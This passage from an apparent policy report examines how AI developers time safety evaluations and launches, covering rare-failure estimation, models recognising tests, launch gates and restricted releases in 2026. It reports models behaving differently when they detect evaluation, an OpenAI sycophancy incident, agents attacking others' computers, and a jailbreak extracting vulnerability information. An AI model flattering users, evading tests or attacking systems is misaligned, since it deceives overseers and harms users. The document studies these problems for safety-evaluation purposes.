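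The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

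This is useful as a warning, but a developer would be rash to rely on it to approve a launch. Jones and colleagues assumed that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. Most of their forecasts also predicted the probability of one exact sentence, such as a statement of which household products make chlorine gas, but a model can give the same information in many other ways.

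Angell and colleagues deal with the last problem by making rare answers more common and then correcting for it. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of this size from 500 answers, while 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. They tried the method only on small models, and it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have.

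*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps, using only the model's answers. If one prompt in ten gets a long answer, one in ten of those gets a very long one, and one in ten of those gets an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. The researchers measured excessive length this way in 12 models, including two leading commercial ones, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits behaviour that comes in degrees, and may not help with a failure that has no milder version. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers say their figures do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

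### What extra machines cannot shorten

Some evaluation work has to happen in sequence. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers give it tools and, if it fails, work out whether the model or their setup was to blame. Then they improve the setup and try again. If they need 15 rounds and each takes a day, more machines won't shorten the 15 days, although several teams could try different approaches at once. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as the minimum suitable for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A team with only that minimum could complete at most 20 one-day rounds.

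Williams and colleagues took eight rounds to build convincing imitations of the tools that coding agents use. Their first, simple version fooled an AI judge 11.6% of the time. The final version, which had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, fooled it 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. AI agents did much of the rewriting, so rounds like these may get shorter as models improve.

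Nubank, a Brazilian bank, had a similar experience with its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that Nubank could simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, but that most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. For safety, Nubank used fake versions of any tools that could change customer records, so the simulation could not show how an agent's earlier changes affect its later work.

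Testers need long runs to find faults that develop slowly. Suppose an agent keeps notes and goes wrong only once it has five days' worth. Running 1,000 copies for a day each cannot reveal the problem, but running 143 copies for a week each might, and both use about 1,000 machine-days. Similarly, if agents pick up bad habits from each other, testers have to run them together long enough for the habits to spread. OpenAI's staff found new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks only when they began using it internally.

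Testers can sometimes save time by starting a model partway through a task. Williams and colleagues did this by giving a new model conversations that an older one had begun, which seems to have caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5. But they were simulating single replies, mostly in ordinary chats. An agent that has worked alone for days may go wrong because of its own earlier mistakes, which another model's history might not contain.

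### Models that recognise a test

Running more trials also helps little if a model behaves differently because it is in a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable from their format, such as an exam-style question.

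This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked to, but not that it does so unprompted or acts on it. Experiments that change a model's awareness are better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. The paper adds that counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

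Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing models' awareness of tests had effects that varied in size and direction between models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose authors include UK government researchers, points out that a model may behave worse in a test if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

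An invented example shows why extra days don't solve this. Suppose a model normally misbehaves once in 1,000 uses, but once in 100,000 when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then about 1 in 50,000. A test with 10,000 prompts has an 18% chance of showing at least one failure, although 10,000 real uses would produce about ten. Further testing would make the estimated failure rate more precise, but it would still be about 50 times too low.

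Extra time can help if testers use it to make the tests more realistic. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, for example, GPT-5.2 suspected it was being tested only 5.1% of the time, about as often as in real conversations.

### How quickly people find malicious packages

Developers build software from packages that other people publish and update. Attackers sometimes take over a package and release a malicious version. One defence is a cooldown, or soak time, during which developers hold off installing a new version in case someone finds a problem with it.

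On July 14, 2026, GitHub changed the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates, so that it waits until a version has been public for at least three days before proposing it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Developers can change the period or turn it off. Security updates are exempt because they repair known holes. This is sensible, but it means the waiting period gives no protection if the repair itself contains malicious code.

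Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, collected five attacks from 2026 with well-documented timelines.

| Package | Date of attack | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|
| lightning | April 30 | 42 minutes |
| keyv | August 4 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| litellm | October 21 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| axios | March 31 | About 3 hours |
| TanStack (42 packages) | May 11 | 4 hours 35 minutes |

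A three-day wait would have avoided all five. Quick removal alone was not enough, because the first known axios infection came 89 seconds after the attacker published the malicious version.

The list is short and probably favours attacks that people noticed quickly, because undiscovered attacks have no timelines. Even if it were a random sample, five out of five would be compatible with up to 45% of attacks taking longer than five hours to remove. Cooldowns also delay a lot of harmless software. Jurković's company, which waits seven days, blocked 71 downloads in the first 12 days, and the ones Jurković checked were all normal releases.

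### Whether anybody is looking

If detection depended on users running into problems, a three-day cooldown would fail once everyone adopted it, because nobody would find the malicious version in that time. Suppose early users normally expose half of all malicious versions within five hours. If 99% of them start waiting and detection slows down in proportion, the remaining 1% will expose only about 10% of malicious versions in three days.

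But some people look for malicious code in packages they don't use themselves. The security company StepSecurity reported the TanStack attack 26 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. If companies like this find half of all malicious versions within five hours, however few people install them, they will find practically all of them within three days. The objection is still partly right, because the package's own community noticed the lightning attack.

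Anyone can inspect a public package during a cooldown, but before launch only the developer and the people it invites can examine a new AI model. The developer therefore has to arrange the testing, because they will learn nothing from a three-week wait in which nobody tests the model.

Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a test detects only a share s of failures, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − sp)^n. In the first example, a grader that overlooks half of the dangerous answers would cut the testers' chance from 9.5% to 4.9%, and they would need twice as many prompts to compensate.

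## How AI developers time safety evaluations and launches

Mozilla and Google publish browser release dates in advance. AI developers launch models about as often, but they don't appear to follow a fixed schedule. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Mozilla, which releases a new version of Firefox every two weeks, puts out three or four in the same period.

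### Frequent launches without a timetable

Frequent launches are a release train only if people know when the next one will be. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safety framework sets an interval between launches. Twelve days after Google's launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

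The fast pace has both technical and competitive causes. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it could launch better ones more often. In a Financial Times report from the same month, summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

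A rival's launch can suddenly change a developer's incentives. In the earlier example of a feature that could wait 42 days for the next release train, waiting was better if the chance of a serious fault was above 4.2%. If a rival's launch triples the loss from each day of delay, the threshold rises to 12.6%. The developer would then hold back a model with a 10% chance of a serious fault before the rival's launch but release it afterwards, even though the model is no safer. Without a timetable, the developer also doesn't know how long the wait will be.

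### What sets off an evaluation

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of tests as a common element of these policies. The table compares OpenAI's two frameworks with the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tests before each launch that the frameworks cover | A system card, or safety report, with each release |
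| Jump in ability | Lighter tests if a model's risks may have changed | Extra analysis if a model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| Elapsed time | A decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models | A risk report every three to six months |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy |
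| What stops a launch | Too much remaining risk after safeguards | The decision-makers' judgment, plus promises to delay in two situations |

In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, and after every three months of further training. The September 2025 version also required a safety review before the launch of any model that had reached a dangerous level of ability.

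The six-monthly check in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a loophole. OpenAI need not update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exception is reasonable if users soon switch to the new model, but the old one may stay in use. A company that launches every few weeks could also rely on the exception repeatedly.

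Anthropic has tried several triggers for safety evaluations. From October 2024, it aimed to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from post-training, whichever came first. In an example from the current policy, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold increase then takes about 7.6 months, and the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubled in speed, the fourfold increase would take only 3.8 months, and a test that depended on time alone would come too late.

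The interval between evaluations was originally three months, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late. The company said the extra days had let its teams get better results out of the model, and it extended the interval to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means finding out the most a model can do). It also wrote in the policy's change log that the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

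This is rare first-hand evidence of a fixed schedule weakening AI safety tests, and OpenOffice.org's testers made a similar complaint about their three-month cycle. But it is also Anthropic's own judgment, given while explaining why it had missed its deadline. Anthropic could have kept the shorter interval and hired more evaluators, though extra staff might not have sped up work that has to be done in sequence.

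In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped using a numerical increase in effective compute as a trigger. It now has to decide whether a model is "significantly more capable". This standard may track danger better than a measure of computing power, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has tested a model when it should have. For a model used only by its own staff, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, starting when it determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It could delay the deadline by taking longer to decide.

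### What can stop a launch

OpenAI's gate covers only large-scale harms. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that passes either gate may still have many ordinary faults, which OpenAI handles through other safety work.

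The burden of proof matters here as much as it did at TSB. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This is the stricter of the two rules for missing tests because an inconclusive result counts against the launch. OpenAI gives this as an example of its caution but does not promise to do it every time.

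Ruling out a dangerous ability also gets harder as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was becoming hard to establish confidently and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

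An OpenAI model reached the company's highest risk level, "Critical", before the company had finished its rules for that level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

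The threshold led to stronger safeguards, as intended, but OpenAI already had a model it wanted to release when it had to decide what would be safe enough. Debian's developers faced the same problem when they voted on firmware after the rest of a release was ready. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by writing the standard before it has the model, although it will then know less about which safeguards work.

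### Clauses about rivals

Both companies allow for the possibility that their rivals will be less careful. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) says that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The framework requires OpenAI to announce any such change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

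Anthropic goes further. It used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic expects to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to meeting the industry standard alone. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and wait as long as necessary while it keeps its lead.
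- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their precautions before going ahead.

The situation that seems most likely in a close race falls between these cases. Several companies have such models, at least one is careless, and the policy requires no delay. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, and its decision in November to hold back new models shows that it can pause without being required to. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are risky anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

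The argument for such clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by stopping alone. Anthropic writes that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is fairly convincing when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a second model with better safeguards adds little risk.

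A competitor's earlier release is a much less convincing reason to deploy when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose each company's model has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster. If one company has already deployed its model, a second deployment raises the total risk from 1% to 1.99%, because the first deployment does not make the second model any safer.

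The exceptions could also trigger one another. If every developer promises only to stay somewhat stricter than the least careful one, a single company's lower standard can lower everyone else's. OpenAI's duty to announce any change would at least make this visible.

### Risk reports on a calendar

Anthropic has a fixed schedule for its risk reports rather than its launches. It publishes a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Each report describes the models' abilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The reports do not have to accompany a launch, so the staff writing them are under less pressure to finish by a launch date.

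In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a cut-off date for its risk reports, similar to a release train's. Each report now describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, so its writers no longer have to add recent changes at short notice. This should improve the analysis, but if the company launches a model the day after one report's cut-off, almost seven months may pass before the next report covers it. The requirement to analyse significantly more capable models separately is meant to fill this gap, but it works only if Anthropic recognises that a model is significantly more capable. The company also publishes a system card with each launch, though it aims to make the risk reports more thorough.

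Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before staff can use a new model. It notes, as one limitation, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If that happened, a report from the spring would be a poor guide to a model launched in the summer.

Outside review of these reports can come too late to affect a decision. The policy requires one if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and has removed important information from the report's public version. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board considers the report.

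### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that this misses dangers that arise during internal use. A final test also reveals little about the developer's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

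Apollo's main example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers belonging to others, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident arose long before the model was finished, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) responded to this incident and to the speed of AI progress by promising that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. These evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR this access.

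OpenAI began more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether training encourages models to subvert the company's controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, and whether it happens when staff use the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

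Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these limited projects fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders the same access as employees. A six-week visit is long enough to examine a set of tests, but it may not coincide with the training or launch of an important model, a problem that permanent access would remove.

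Giving evaluators access does not by itself delay a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. None of these announcements gives an evaluator the power to stop a launch. Publicity may still put pressure on OpenAI, particularly because it has agreed that Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work. That is an improvement on the contracts described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required outside testers to get OpenAI's approval before publishing research on its unreleased models.

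OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes different precautions for each stage. Researchers keep models in isolated environments, the company tests and closely monitors models before and during staff use, and the safeguards for public release are meant to handle large-scale misuse. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run.

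These stages can provide evidence before the release decision. If staff use a model for six weeks before launch, the people who approve its release can draw on six weeks of experience, much as Firefox's managers learn from Nightly and Beta. The benefit disappears if managers set a launch date first and shorten the stages to fit, as TSB did with its tests.

### From six months to a few days

The best-known figures for the length of safety tests come from press reports about OpenAI and are now dated. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one person familiar with the work said they discovered dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If OpenAI had launched after one month, it presumably would not have known about those capabilities at launch.

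In 2024, OpenAI's safety staff reportedly squeezed their final tests of GPT-4o into about a week. The company had already sent out invitations to a launch party. "They planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch," one source said. The early invitations suggest that managers expected the tests to confirm a decision they had already made.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o sounds different. It told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that more than 100 outside testers had tried versions of the model "for several months before deployment". They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Both accounts could be true, since outside testers may have spent months with early versions while the staff responsible for the final safety decision had only a week with a nearly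 finished one.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives the time as less than a week in some cases. One tester told the Financial Times that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. Some outsiders may have started sooner here too, since OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply by January 10, 2025 to try its next models. OpenAI said this would not replace its formal tests.

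| Date | What people tested or reviewed | Who | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Testers for OpenAI | Up to six months | Windows Central |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, final tests | OpenAI's safety staff | About a week | Press reports |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, earlier versions | Over 100 outside testers | Several months | OECD |
| April 2025 | o3 | Staff and outside groups | Days | The Decoder |
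| 2025 | Methods for testing the gpt-oss open models | Outside reviewers | Several weeks | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce | Six weeks, planned | Transluce |
| November 2026 | Models in training, testing and internal use | Six people from Apollo | Four months, planned | Apollo Research |

These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The first four rows describe tests of a particular model before its launch. The last three describe reviews of methods or longer investigations that may not be tied to any launch. The reports on GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 also rely heavily on unnamed people, some of whom were unhappy with the company. A period of several months is weak evidence of effort, since an outside tester may have used the model for only a few hours during that time.

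Published accounts often leave out how long outside testers had access to a model. OpenAI describes outside tests of GPT-5 covering cyberattacks, laboratory work, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods, but not how many days each group had. Publishing the start and end dates of access would take a developer almost no effort and would help readers judge what the testers could reasonably have found.

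### Whether shorter periods mean weaker tests

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The claim about speed is plausible for tests with fixed questions, since a computer can ask thousands of them overnight.

As a rough model based on GPT-4, suppose testers have a 50% chance of finding a particular dangerous ability within two months, with the same chance of finding it on each day until they do. They would then have about an 8% chance of finding it within a week. Automation would have to make their work more than eight times as fast for a week of testing to be as effective as two months. Later testers probably need less time than this suggests, because they can reuse methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent. But a newer model may have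 abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Short tests are also more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. OpenAI treats the results of a one-time test as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to improve the model's performance. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 20% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who can recognise success and makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools or instructions could raise that chance further, and Anthropic has admitted that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques of this kind.

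The slowest tests seem to be cut back first, as they were at Ericsson. Developers can measure the worst a model could do by fine-tuning it, or giving it extra training, on a dangerous subject such as biology. This takes specially prepared data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no rule required fine-tuning and that the company followed best practice.

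If a new model is no better at biology than one that passed a thorough test, it may be reasonable to reuse the older result instead of repeating the test. But the developer needs a quick test that reliably shows whether the new model is better, and o3-mini reasons through problems in a way that GPT-4o does not. The argument also applies only to abilities, because a model that is no more capable than its predecessor may still be more willing to deceive people.

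OpenAI's 2025 framework combines the two approaches, with quick automated tests for frequent launches and "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests still work. This is sensible as long as the deeper tests happen often enough. The quick tests could stop working unnoticed between deeper tests, and a developer that launches every few weeks might release several models in that time.

The length of testing before launch is also becoming a less useful measure of safety work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and staff use, as well as fixed tests and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. A week of final tests after months of monitoring is very different from a week in which testers first see the model. Nobody has yet compared how many dangerous failures long and short evaluations missed, so the effect of the shorter periods on users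 is unknown.

### Whether testers saw the version that people got

Developers can give testers more time by letting them start before training ends. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were almost identical to the final models.

Test results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the released model if later training changes the behaviour being tested. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI has shown that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what the user asked for. An early checkpoint could therefore look more honest than the released model. A model's knowledge of chemistry is less likely to change in the last few days of training.

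The two main kinds of safety test also need different versions of a model. Testers measuring what a model can do want a version with few safeguards, because a refusal hides its abilities. OpenAI gave some outside groups such versions of GPT-5. This testing can begin early, but testing whether the safeguards hold requires the exact combination of model, filters and monitoring that the public will use, which may not exist until shortly before launch.

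Suppose outside testers receive a checkpoint four weeks before training ends, and the developer launches the model a week after it ends. The testers could spend the first four weeks looking for dangerous abilities and working out how to attack the model, then spend the last week repeating the tests that worried them most on the finished model and trying to break its final safeguards. Testers who receive only the finished model must do all of this in one week, while those who receive only the checkpoint never test the version that the public will use.

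## What can be held back when an AI model is not ready

If late tests find a fault in a new part of Firefox, Mozilla can usually switch that part off and ship the rest. An AI developer whose new model is too good at breaking into computers can't switch off that ability separately, because training adjusts the model's weights together and much of what helps a model find security flaws also helps it fix ordinary bugs. The developer can train the model further to refuse dangerous requests, but the new version needs testing too.

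A developer can mostly hold back things outside the weights: the model's tools, some of its answers, or access for some users. The developer can also release an earlier checkpoint or release nothing.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

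Ordinary software can also have faults that appear only when developers combine their work. One Mozilla engineer suspected this had happened with Firefox, but Mozilla could respond by reverting a patch. To remove one change from GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update without it and test how the remaining changes behaved together. Ten optional changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, far too many for a developer to keep a tested spare version of each.

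OpenAI tested the combination before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered attempts to misuse the model, and no pre-launch test specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well.

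The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. This is easier to see in hindsight, since testers' unease is strong evidence only if they rarely feel it about updates that turn out well. But the A/B test was a poor check for flattery, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered.

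OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, a problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty update for up to five days, though in milder form towards the end. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

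Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to have volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. The new rule moves some of the burden of proof back to the people who want to launch, but managers still have to judge how much concern justifies blocking a launch.

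### Restrictions around the model

A developer might withhold web browsing and the ability to run programs, since a model without these tools can do less damage by itself. This works best inside the developer's own app. Customers who reach the model through a programming interface can write software that carries out the model's suggestions, giving it the tools the developer withheld. OpenAI acknowledged in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its tests could not cover every way of combining a model with other tools.

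Filters block some requests and answers but leave the model's abilities intact. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5's filters include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers are set to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them should reach only low-risk answers.

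The safety margin inconveniences honest users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 is a real attack. Even if the filter catches every attack, it will interrupt about 400 harmless sessions for each attack it stops. Those interruptions may be justified if they prevent a serious cyberattack. Developers also have to know what a filter should detect, and before April 2025 OpenAI wasn't testing for flattery.

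The developer can instead limit access to people it has checked. Google runs the Fairwind programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that the programme has over 650 partners, who must pass a background check, log their use and restrict access to their internal security teams. These rules make misuse harder, although an attacker could still steal a login or recruit an employee. The rules offer little protection if the model itself misbehaves. Security teams are also unusual users, and they would be unlikely to notice that a model gives bad advice to someone lonely or angry.

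An earlier checkpoint is a good fallback if people have already used it widely, as with the previous GPT-4o. An unreleased checkpoint has no record of wide use, and it may contain the same fault or lack later safety training. Anthropic also falls back on an older model for single requests. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The surest way to stop customers from misusing a model is to release nothing, as Anthropic chose to do with its new advanced models in November 2026. But this also denies the model to people who would have used it to find and fix security flaws, and the developer's own staff may still use it.

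### Three restricted releases in 2026

The US government was involved in all three of the restrictions below, though only Anthropic was under a formal order.

| Model | Dates of restriction | Who had access | What people tested in that time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | No customers | A reported way around the safeguards, and a new classifier | The government lifted its export controls |
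| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | About 20 companies at first | Resistance to misuse, and whether the safeguards blocked ordinary work | The Commerce Department reportedly approved wider release |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 to November 10 | Selected cyber defenders | Google's safeguards, which it was still adjusting | Google opened access to paying users |

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it could not block only foreign nationals and suspended both models for everyone.

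During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the trick gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it also reports that researchers from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

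Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, Anthropic says the answers that get past the classifier may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it looks for patterns of misuse as well as single requests. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging work than before.

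On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Without such a standard, neither the company nor its users could know in advance what conditions had to be met before the model was restored. Older open-source projects that promised to "release when it's ready" had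 much the same problem.

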